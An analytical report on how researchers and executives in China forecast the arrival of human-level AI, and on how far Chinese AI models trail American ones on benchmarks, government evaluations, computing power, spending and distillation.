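The largest surveys are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks like jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

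HLMI is a higher standard than AGI. An AGI has to match people at most cognitive tasks, while HLMI also has to do physical jobs such as plumbing better than human workers and at lower cost. Someone could therefore consistently expect AGI in 2030 and HLMI in 2050.

Respondents do not name a single year. Grace and colleagues ask half of them how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They ask the other half how likely it is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points, and the researchers fit a smooth rising curve to them, using a standard formula called a gamma distribution. They then average everybody's curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI being feasible within t years, the probability for a group of n people is

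F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent.

Suppose three researchers see a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 10, 30 and 100 years, respectively. If they put the chance of it arriving within 30 years at 90, 50 and 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, so the group's forecast is 30 years. Averaging their three dates would give 47 years. When the probabilities are averaged instead, a respondent who answers "never" makes the group's date somewhat later but not infinite.

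The result depends heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds almost the same as asking when they would be able to do every task, but the date for occupations was 2116 and the date for tasks was 2047. Survey dates are therefore more useful for comparing groups that answered the same question at the same time than as forecasts.

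### Respondents who studied in China

Katja Grace and others ran the first of these surveys in May and June 2016. They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21 percent, responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents overall gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. The figure was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America.

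The gap between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, was slightly larger. Respondents who took their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years (2044), while those who took it in the United States gave a median of 76 years (2092).

Seniority and citation counts did not explain the difference. In a regression that controlled for both, along with gender and the form of the question, people who had studied in North America expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as long as people who had studied in Asia. The uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times, but stays well above 1, which would mean no difference.

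The gap was much smaller for ordinary jobs. Both groups expected machines to be able to drive trucks in a little over 10 years. The Asian group's predictions were about 10 years earlier for shop assistants and surgeons, and 64 years earlier for the automation of all jobs. If people who had studied in Asia were simply more optimistic about AI, they should have predicted an earlier date for trucks too. The groups differed most on remote and abstract questions, where respondents have the least evidence. In Xiamen in 2009, Goertzel had similarly found Chinese students less sceptical about human-level AI than Americans, but neither observation explains where the attitude comes from.

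Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. The overall date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. In both new rounds, respondents with first degrees from Asia again expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

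In 2023 the regional comparison covered 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. The Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other groups combined. This gap is not comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between the Asian group and North Americans alone. Europeans were much closer to the Asian group in 2016, so including them makes the gap look smaller. Grace and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each region but did not give its date, and they did not separate China from the rest of Asia.

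By 2023, then, researchers worldwide had arrived at almost the same date, 2047, as the Chinese graduates had given in 2016.

### Why these figures do not describe researchers in China

Grace and her co-authors used where respondents earned their first degree as a proxy for nationality, and they note that many of the Asian respondents had moved away. The survey therefore counts someone with a first degree from Tsinghua as Chinese even if they now work at Google in California.

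The 2016 figure for China also comes from a small sample. Only 259 people answered the HLMI question, and about 30 percent of all survey respondents had studied in Asia. If that share held for the HLMI question, fewer than 80 of the answers came from people who had studied in China or elsewhere in Asia.

The invitations went only to authors at leading international conferences, which left out many engineers at Chinese companies, and scientists who publish mainly in Chinese or in other fields, such as neuroscience. Response rates are a smaller problem. In 2023, people in Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, which could distort the result only if those who replied held very different views from those who did not.

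### Surveys inside China

CSET surveyed scientists in China between January and March 2020 for its study of brain-inspired AI. It invited nearly 850 people, and 49 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 74 percent thought that brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, which CSET defined as intelligence equal to a human's or better. Among those who expected AGI, 63 percent thought it was more than ten years away.

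These percentages represent very few people. About 36 respondents expected AGI, and about 23 of them expected it after 2030. Specialists in brain-inspired AI mostly chose this later period, while people from AI and neuroscience more broadly split evenly between five to ten years and more than ten. CSET suggests that hands-on research makes people more sober, which is plausible, but the broader group's even split was only about eight people on each side. The survey also coincided with the Spring Festival and the outbreak of Covid-19. Its advantage over the conference surveys is that its respondents worked in China, although 86 percent had studied or worked abroad.

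*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang, reports a much larger survey from 2021, with 1,032 valid answers collected between 18 May and 14 July. Zeng is deputy director of the brain-inspired laboratory at the Institute of Automation, and Sun worked with him at a centre for long-term AI. They posted the questionnaire online for anyone to answer, shared it on WeChat, and invited 63 senior experts through BAAI and three national computing and automation societies.

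Open recruitment brought in a mixed group. Only 29 percent, or about 300 people, worked in AI, as scholars or in technical development. Another 27 percent came from other natural sciences, 5 percent from the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent from other professions. People who enjoy thinking about strong AI were probably more likely to open the link and send it to like-minded friends.

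Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both superintelligence and AGI, which they defined as AI that can do everything a person can. They asked whether strong AI could be built, whether it should be, when it would arrive, whether it could live in harmony with people, and whether it would threaten human existence. More than 76 percent of respondents working in AI thought it could be built. Among all respondents, 77 percent thought it should be built and 68 percent thought it would pose an existential risk, which means that many held both views. Support for building it was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64 percent.

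When the 63 experts were asked when human-level AI would arrive, the most common answer was 2050 and the second most common was "after 2120". They also rated how far autonomous AI could get by 2030 on a scale of animals. About a fifth chose the fruit fly, 16 percent the rat, and 5 percent (three people) the human level. Another 27 percent expected no autonomous AI by then.

In Zeng and Sun's analysis of this survey, 89 percent of participants chose one of the listed dates, which included "after 2120", and most of the rest presumably chose "never". But Zeng and Sun also write that around 90 percent found "after 2120" more promising, and Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, repeat this as a finding that around 90 percent expected strong AI only after 2120. That figure is the total for all the dates, and it cannot be the share for "after 2120" alone if 2050 was the most popular answer.

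Zeng and Sun used the same number to suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign ones. They compared it with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2109 as the year by which they were 90 percent confident of HLMI. But the share of people who choose a date measures something different from each person's confidence in a date. Walsh's experts gave 2061 as the year by which HLMI had an even chance, which is later than the most popular answer in China. The two surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so they do not show whether Chinese or foreign researchers expected HLMI sooner.

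In April 2024, Corvino and Li ran their own survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. The question didn't specify a date, so the results reveal little about when students expect this to happen. Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely to agree than Peking University students.

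The two surveys that asked people in China when they expected human-level AI date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks researchers in China the same question. The worldwide forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, so the earlier Chinese answers are a poor guide to what the same people think now.

### What individuals have said

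The best-known late forecast is by Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu. At a conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that people were talking about AGI in two or five years but that he thought it was more than ten years away, NBC Bay Area reports. Elon Musk had recently predicted it by 2026. Li also told the audience that he feared AI was not improving fast enough, according to Yicai Global.

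Baidu has a commercial reason to prefer this view. Robin Li argues that the value of AI lies in applications, such as Baidu's robotaxis, and customers are more likely to invest in applications now if they do not expect AGI to replace them in two years. In a TIME interview, Li still contrasted China's practical approach with an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI (Campbell, 2026).

On 30 September 2025, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said that by 2030 AI might surpass people in some respects but would fall short in many others, and that superintelligence was too vague a concept for a specific timeline (Business Day, 2025). A week earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* made Zhang's remarks sound like a firm forecast, but he was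 mostly objecting to the term. His prediction that AI might surpass people in some respects had arguably come true by the end of 2026, when AI was settling mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI could start to replace some human work in 5 to 10 years and could take over most of it in 10 to 20, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. The Daily Star's *AI could replace human jobs in 10-20 years, warns DeepSeek researcher* reports a stronger version of the second stage, in which AI could take over "the rest of work". Chen also said that the AI revolution will have succeeded when it has replaced the vast majority of jobs, in a passage translated by Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*.

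News reports treated this as a warning about jobs, but it is also one of the boldest dated forecasts by anyone at a Chinese laboratory. Companies usually take years to adopt a technology after it becomes feasible, so if AI is to take over most work by 2045, it must be able to do that work earlier. The researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2116. Doing most work is easier than doing every job, but that hardly explains a difference of about 70 years.

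Forecasts from 2026 are more about milestones than AGI itself. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned of its dangers for human oversight. Those remarks don't give a date for AGI. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion article in Yicai Global by Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu, cites researchers who see little scientific value in predicting exactly when a singularity will come.

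Robot makers are much readier to give dates:

- In September, the head of a company that develops robot "brains" said humanoids could do most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but that they would take much longer to become useful at home (AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026)).
- The same month, Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, expected robots to reach their "GPT-3.5" stage in three to five years, as reported by Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*.
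- In October, the chief executive of Unitree expected a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids in one to two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

The first version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the last two forecasts may give dates two or three years apart for the same event. Neither is a forecast of human-level AI. GPT-3.5 was useful and popular but far from matching people at most tasks, and a robot at the equivalent stage would also be far from matching them.

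The table lists the main dates, with answers given as a number of years converted to calendar years. It includes Huang Tiejun's 2019 hope for a machine structured like the human brain.

| When | Who | Forecast of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Conference authors with Chinese first degrees | HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2044 |
| 2016 | Conference authors with American first degrees | HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2092 |
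| 2019 | Huang Tiejun and colleagues | Brain-like machine | About 2039 |
| Early 2020 | About 36 scientists in China who expected AGI | AGI | After 2030, for 63 percent |
| Mid-2021 | 1,032 people in China, 29 percent of them in AI | Strong AI | 2050 the most popular answer |
| 2023 | Conference authors worldwide | HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2047 |
| May 2024 | Robin Li, Baidu | AGI | After 2034 |
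| September 2025 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | AI better than people in some respects only | By 2030 |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli, DeepSeek | AI could take over most human work | 2035 to 2045 |

### Why Chinese forecasts sound later

Chinese researchers and founders may be cautious in public. Geopolitechs observes that official Chinese statements on AGI are more guarded than the American debate, where people argue about its arrival almost daily. A founder who needs good relations with officials has little to gain from announcing that human workers will be obsolete by 2030, especially when the government's targets focus on using existing AI.

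But caution alone does not explain the evidence well. The robot makers also depend on official goodwill, yet they name dates as short as a year. Chen spoke about the end of most human work at a conference in China that officials watch closely. The most popular date in Zeng and Sun's anonymous survey was 2050, which suggests that Chinese researchers do not privately expect AGI much sooner than they say. But the survey is five years old, and most of the respondents did not work in AI. Anonymity can also be imperfect. Corvino and Li had to collect students' WeChat IDs to pay them, and they acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought were expected.

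Incentives may influence American forecasts at least as much as Chinese ones. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money for enormous data centres, while Baidu sells products that customers can use today. Musk's forecast also shows that an early date isn't always well informed. With less than a month of 2026 left, the best AI agent still fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

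The forecasts differ partly because people define the target differently. Altman and Zhang both gave the year 2030 but disagreed about what would exist by then. Robin Li was talking about AGI, Chen about jobs, and the surveyed researchers about AI doing every task more cheaply than human workers. Putting these forecasts on one timeline makes some people look more pessimistic when they are only answering a harder question.

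The date of a forecast also matters, but accounting for it makes the puzzle harder. Forecasters have generally predicted earlier dates as AI has improved, so a Chinese executive speaking in 2025 should sound more optimistic than a Chinese graduate answering in 2016. Some of the surveys' forecasts also look wrong now. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but it had solved several such problems by late 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI that could be used to calibrate their forecasts.

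The main explanation is probably that the surveys are mostly of academics, while the public forecasts come from people who run or work for companies. In the United States, these groups' forecasts are very far apart. American graduates in the 2016 survey gave 2092 for HLMI, and even the worldwide date from 2023 is 17 years after Altman's date for superintelligence. The forecasts are close together in China, where Chen's range of 2035 to 2045 includes the 2044 that Chinese graduates gave in 2016, and Robin Li's "more than ten years" is compatible with that date. Chinese executives sound late mainly because listeners compare them with the heads of a few American laboratories, whose dates are also much earlier than those of most American researchers surveyed.

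## How far behind the leading American laboratories China is

The American laboratories whose leaders give the earliest dates for AGI also have the strongest models. In most comparisons from 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models released three to eight months earlier.

That figure covers only models that outsiders can use. American laboratories also have better models that they have not released, far more computing power, and a record of finding methods that others then adopt. These four gaps can widen or narrow independently. For example, a company might copy last year's best model within a few months without knowing how to build a better one.

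### How to count the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between the public release of its weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which allows comparisons between models from different years.

On 4 November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

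Kimi did not get worse in those 29 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong open model comes out. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore look better for China than one made a month or two later.

The count also does not measure how far ahead the leader is. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, but the lag would still have been 93 days if it had scored 500. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this kind of lag the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. In July, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months on one index. On the same index, the trend suggested that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, until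 March 2027, 11 months later.

A six-month lag matters more when AI is improving faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks about a third as long (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, a model six months behind could complete tasks an eighth as long.

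### One model, several lags

Estimates of the gap depend a lot on the test, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. When Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, scaling01 found it about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the index of Epoch AI, a research group. The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks, which suited Kimi K3. Epoch AI's index depends less on hand-picked weights because it uses a statistical model to estimate each model's general ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

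Results on individual tests differ even more. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first for web page code in a ranking based on people's preferences. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

Press estimates varied just as widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that an American lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared. Four months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the gap could grow to nine months. It gave Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that difference arose because the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as how often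 a model makes up an answer. The nine months was a forecast, and Raschka measured a gap of three months soon afterwards.

Private tests, which developers cannot see, usually show a larger lag than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Questions from public tests circulate online and can end up in training data, and companies know which scores their customers will look up. Private tests are the better guide to progress towards AGI, which would have to handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

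### Government evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

CAISI treats models as students and test questions as an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the probability of a right answer is

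p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

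On three tests of contest mathematics, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. The gap was much larger on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. It was also much larger on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, where they scored 46 and 79 percent. In cybersecurity the scores were 32 and 71 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's from a sample of the tasks.

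CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. Two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each among the nine it reported, so two of DeepSeek's worst results made up two-fifths of the total weight. An evaluator who gave most of the weight to mathematics would have found a shorter lag. CAISI committed to the tests before seeing any results, which makes deliberate selection against DeepSeek less likely.

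It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

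These trends depend partly on the starting date. DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 on a composite of four tests where OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 95.5, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was likewise smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. A chart that starts when the gap was this small will probably show China falling behind.

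The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it averaged 32.2 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

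Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. For open models alone, Epoch AI (2026) measured an average lag of four months from January to May. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

| Models | Test | Lag in months | Source |
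|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's general index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, some tests private | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 | scaling01 |
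| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 | Raschka |

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Dating this level of ability from Fable 5's release therefore puts it three and a half months too late.

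ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, on the view that Chinese companies tend to rush their best models out. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate of seven months, this puts the lead at about nine months. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, and the two months is the writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check.

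This is the gap that could matter most if a laboratory gets close to AGI. The laboratory could use the system for its own research for months before selling access. During that time, the public rankings would not change and competitors would have nothing to copy.

### Chips and computation

In January Alibaba's Lin Junyang told the AGI-Next summit that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

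The gap in production is even wider. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice on AI risk. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory.

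In mid-2026 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng estimated that about four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia, and that Chinese hardware is two years behind. At that ratio, matching 25,000 Nvidia chips would take 100,000 from Huawei, plus the electricity and cabling to run them. China has plenty of electricity, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it can't be turned into useful computation without chips and memory. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of chips into one system. Graylin and colleagues think this works for training but does much less to lower the cost of serving users.

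Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with American chips. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, which fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabelled banned chips with an invented brand name. The largest source is computing rented abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on overseas rentals, and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed models because it has fewer advanced chips.

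IFP reckons from past progress that a 16-fold advantage in computation should be worth about 13 months. Since each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computation before it, the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio r:

lead in months ≈ 13 × log r / log 16

Each doubling of the gap in computation then adds a little over three months to the American lead. Lin's range of 10 to 100 times would mean a lead of 11 to 22 months, and the 50-fold gap in production would mean about 18. If the American laboratories gave up half their computation, their lead would shrink by only about three months.

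The formula assumes that both sides use their computation equally well and for the same things. Lin complained that serving customers takes up most of Qwen's chips, which suggests that the gap in computation for research is larger than the gap in total computation. Yet the lag testers measure is only about half what the formula predicts. The two main possible explanations are Chinese engineering and copying.

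### What the companies spend

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, 80,000 Hours reports. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate project was to spend $500 billion over four years. At that rate, DeepSeek's reported funding of nearly $16 billion would last about a month and a half.

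Qian adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Both figures make China a less attractive place to work, but they also make its results look more efficient. A company that trails by several months with 5 percent of its rival's staff is either getting a lot out of each researcher or relying heavily on work done elsewhere.

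Revenue may matter more than any single funding round. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, and Graylin and colleagues found that users in China pay little for AI services other than video generation. American laboratories can spend revenue from customers on the next training run. ByteDance and Alibaba can fund AI from their other businesses, but start-ups need patient investors to sustain a long search for an untested route to AGI.

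### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American laboratories now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that takes a lot of computation. A developer who has the stronger model's worked solutions can skip much of that trial and error.

DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own largest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows how well training on a larger model's output works, but it is not evidence of copying from Americans, because both models were DeepSeek's.

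The evidence of copying comes mainly from Anthropic. It reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributes 151 million messages over three months to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has the records, but it also wants Congress to outlaw the practice. The message counts also don't show how much the copying improved the companies' models.

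The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

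Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China should lose through its lack of chips. By the formula above, that is equivalent to having four times the computation. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

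Beren (2026) strongly disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that a stronger model's outputs give a new reasoning model a useful start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that Chinese laboratories would keep advancing without them.

Little evidence is available for IFP's estimate, which draws on a few cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Good engineering could also account for some of the months in the estimate. ChinaTalk doubts the engineering explanation, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and can also adopt whatever the Chinese publish. It prefers a broader explanation that it calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Followers know which methods work and can buy older training data for a fraction of the original price. Chinese laboratories would keep most of these advantages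 even if Anthropic blocked every Chinese account.

If the critics are right that China would be 13 or 14 months behind with nobody to follow, its best models would be about as capable as American ones were in the autumn of 2025. That would be a serious setback, but laboratories that could get that far unaided would still be among the most capable in the world.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation now offer a better test of how much Chinese laboratories depend on it. Anthropic says the defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways round them. If the lag stays near six months through 2027, the dependence was probably exaggerated. A lag of a year would support IFP, but not conclusively, because the United States is restricting chip rentals at the same time.

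ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would no longer distil other companies' models, and admitted that stopping was causing it to fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking hard. The Information gave a different reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. ByteDance's progress will show how quickly a Chinese laboratory with its resources can improve without training on the outputs of American models.

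### The odds given at AGI-Next

At AGI-Next in January, Tang Jie warned against taking comfort from China's lead in open models. He said that the best American models are mostly closed, so beating the open ones proves little, and that the real gap "might still be widening". Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) also reported that speakers thought the gap was wide and could grow.

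The moderator then asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (2029 to 2031). Lin called this a dangerous question. When pressed for a number, he said 20 percent, which he considered very optimistic. He thought having few chips might help, because it forces people to design their software and hardware to work well together, while those with plenty can waste them.

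Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "quite high" but gave no figure, according to ChinaTalk's translation. He said China would have to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and its companies would need business customers who pay well for AI, as American ones do. He worried most about the shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. He thought time would help, since OpenAI had begun this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese companies only in 2023.

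Lin and Yao may disagree less than they seem to, because nobody defined "leading", and a company could lead in users or revenue without having the most capable model. Lin's 20 percent is also not a forecast about AGI, which might arrive before 2029 or long after 2031. His estimate is still informative because his job gave him strong reason to sound confident.

In July, Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that China was roughly five years from having usable versions of the most advanced lithography machines. If so, China would meet Yao's condition on chips only at the very end of the moderator's period, or after it.

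### Who finds the next method

No index measures the ability to find new methods, so the evidence is mostly historical. scaling01 sees one or two real breaks in the trend of AI progress over about five years. Reasoning models caused the clear one in 2024, and the more doubtful one came in November 2025, when agents took off with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both began in American laboratories. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the first reasoning models with R1, 130 days later by Raschka's count.

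Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries, especially in using chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's attention design is the best-known example. But AI Under Heaven argues that the laboratories mostly use even these discoveries to build products like the American ones. A source told its author that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had not come out. Liang said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work as well as imitate.

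If AGI needs only more computation and refinements of known methods, China will probably reach it after the United States, and the lag in released models is a fair guess at the delay. The gap in chips could lengthen the delay, particularly if AI does most of the research in the last steps. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested that this kind of self-improvement may need infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built.

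If AGI needs something nobody has yet, such as a working form of continual learning, a six-month lag on today's benchmarks is much less useful for predicting who will find it. Liang compares that search to a lucky draw and thinks it takes few chips, which would give a Chinese team a real chance. But more chips and more researchers still improve the odds, and Yao complained that Chinese researchers are reluctant to attempt this kind of work at all. The first good evidence against Yao's view would be a Chinese method that American laboratories had to spend months trying to copy.
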